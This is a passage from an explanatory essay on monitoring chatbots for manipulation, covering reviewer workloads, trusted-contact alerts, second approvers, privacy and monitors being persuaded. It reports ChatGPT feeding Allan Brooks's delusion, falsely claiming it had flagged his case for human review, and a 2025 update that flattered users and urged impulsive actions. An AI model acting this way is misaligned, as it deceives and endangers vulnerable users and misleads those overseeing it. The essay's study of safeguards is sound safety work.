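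Human reviewers also have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). If an automated monitor flagged one chat a week from one user in 1,000, reviewers would receive about 900,000 chats a week. At ten minutes each, these would take about 150,000 hours to read, or the full working week of 3,750 people.

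Cox reports that OpenAI also has hundreds of contractors read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies, partly to make it less flattering. Their job is to improve the model, so they are unlikely to help the person whose chat they are reading. But their work may protect later users from the same influence if it makes ChatGPT flatter less.

Reviewers also need a way to notice influence that builds up over weeks. OpenAI has developed safety summaries, which carry relevant context from one conversation to another. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI found that the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The published tests concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A similar summary could record that Ruth used to dislike risk and has stopped mentioning her brother. But if the summary left this out, every monitor who relied on it would miss the change.

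### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). After about three weeks, Brooks came out of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

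These accounts contain no evidence that anyone had given ChatGPT a hidden aim, so whether this was manipulation depends on the definition. The case is still a useful test of layers of human monitors, because Brooks plainly needed someone to step in.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, later read the whole conversation with Brooks's permission. In his analysis, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such tools on ChatGPT conversations at the time. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety process. So either OpenAI was not using a monitor it had, or nobody acted on the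 monitor's alerts.

In that period, human investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A copy of the same article from the MIT Media Lab adds that safety researchers had suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small, and OpenAI did not adopt the suggestion until months later.

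When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation and that the case was "marked for human review". Neither was true, because ChatGPT had no way to request a review. Its reassurance could have stopped Brooks from complaining, which is the role of the accomplice who stays behind with the victim in Goffman's confidence trick.

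Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff and described severe psychological harm. They told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked them to escalate the case, they sent general advice about chatbots' mistakes. He then sent more detail, including files of excerpts, and again got no meaningful answer. A better reply would have come too late to prevent his ordeal, but it might have helped OpenAI protect other users.

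A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read a million words, which is too long to do for every long conversation. But someone could read a sample from each week, or ask Brooks's family whether he had changed. Another chatbot can give a second opinion, especially if it has not been agreeing with the user for weeks. Adler recommends encouraging people to start new chats, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long ones.

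### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the company detects signs of serious distress. For users in general, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how ChatGPT encourages people in distress to contact a professional or someone they trust. But the user decides whether to do so, and someone who thinks he is saving the world, as Brooks did, may see no reason to call anyone.

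An alert could reach a parent who knows things the company doesn't, such as that their daughter has stopped sleeping. But an alert triggered by distress will miss a teenager who is delighted with a chatbot's bad advice.

In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That verdict covers the whole product, so it doesn't give a hit rate or false alarm rate for the alerts. To measure those, testers could run invented conversations, some dangerous and some merely gloomy, through linked accounts and record which ones led to an alert and how long it took.

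Choosing the contact is harder for adults. If Jane, from the story about subtle coercive control, named Rob as her trusted contact, alerts about her chats would give him another way to monitor her. So users should be able to choose someone privately, change their mind, and decide how much that person will learn. The system might tell the contact only that Ruth could use a call, without sharing anything she wrote.

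A relative who intervenes can also make things worse. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with serious mental illness who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. After an altercation with Taylor, his father called the police, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. Few parents will know what to do in such a crisis, so an alert should at least tell the contact where to find specialist help.

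### A second person to approve serious decisions

A second approver doesn't have to recognise manipulation. Ruth's bank could require her brother's agreement, or a two-day wait, for any transfer above a limit she had chosen in advance. The rule would apply even if the chatbot had used no recognisable tactic and every monitor had missed the manipulation. The English procedure for guarantees between couples also doesn't depend on anyone detecting manipulation.

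If the chatbot has taught Ruth a fluent case for the fund, she will only repeat it when her brother asks why she wants to invest, so he would need other evidence. He could ask an independent adviser about the fund, or find out whether she could afford to lose the money. Those checks would be useful whether the idea came from a chatbot, a fraudster or Ruth herself.

The rule protects only decisions that pass through the approver. It would not have helped Brooks, who spent 300 hours rather than one large sum. It would also restrict people who are making an unusual but sensible choice, and an approver who signs 50 forms a day may soon stop reading them. The rule therefore suits decisions that are rare, expensive and hard to reverse.

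### When the monitor is persuaded too

A monitor who reads the chatbot's arguments may come to believe them. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT could not report a conversation to the company. Yet its claims to have reported one were so insistent that he began to wonder whether it now could. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not.

Adler's experience is one anecdote, but other reviewers could be persuaded too, since they read the same kind of replies that were more persuasive than elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Reviewers who are asked to look for manipulation may be more suspicious, but suspicion alone would not have been enough for Adler to know what ChatGPT could do.

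One precaution is to give each monitor different material. One could read the chatbot's instructions before the chat, another could check its claims against outside sources, and a third could see only what Ruth planned at the start and what she plans now. The third monitor would never read the chatbot's case for the fund, and so could not be persuaded by it. All three monitors should record their answers separately before discussing them. Otherwise one confident monitor could persuade the other two, and their answers would no longer be independent.

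AI monitors may need similar separation. A monitor built on the same model as the chatbot could make the same factual errors, or fail to flag the same flattery. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also argue for a monitor that doesn't share the chatbot company's incentives, since a company that profits from long conversations has a reason to tolerate whatever prolongs them.

### Privacy

Monitoring exposes the private conversations it is meant to protect. In one survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Cox reports that OpenAI's contractors don't see usernames and that the company tries to remove personal information first, but OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. One person who works with the chats did not think users realised that anyone was reading their conversations. In Europe,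 a 2025 court ruling requires the company that collects the data to tell them, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

People who know that a stranger may read their chats might stop asking about abuse, debt or suicidal thoughts. They would then miss any good advice the chatbot could give, and the monitors would have less to detect.

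OpenAI has described a plan to encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. The plan would protect Ruth's privacy, but reviewers probably wouldn't see the chatbot's advice about her savings.

A monitor on Ruth's device could reduce this conflict by warning her without sending the conversation to anyone. AI Watchdog uses a freely available model partly for this reason, although in the experiment it ran on the researchers' server. Ruth could then decide whether to show a flagged passage to her brother, though she might never do so if she trusted the chatbot completely.

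### Which lessons carry over from human manipulators?

Experiments with chatbots directly support the findings from the human cases that targets often don't notice they are being manipulated, and that facts about the manipulator's aim help people more than general advice to be careful. The calculation about shared errors applies to any group of monitors, but the 40% and 30% figures are invented. Nobody has measured how often different layers miss the same manipulative chats.

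The case for relatives, private meetings and second approvers rests on an analogy with manipulation by people. Bank staff have stopped scams by delaying a payment and asking for details, and similar questions might help someone misled by a chatbot. But scam victims often believe that a lover or police officer depends on them, and some chatbot users may feel no such loyalty. Others may be more attached to a companion chatbot than to anyone they could name as a contact. Reactance can make a daughter defend a boyfriend, and it might make these users defend the chatbot.

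Companies can also change how a chatbot behaves with everyone, whereas banks have no such control over fraudsters. In spring 2025, an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it validated users' doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The withdrawal protected people who had never noticed the flattery and might have ignored a warning.
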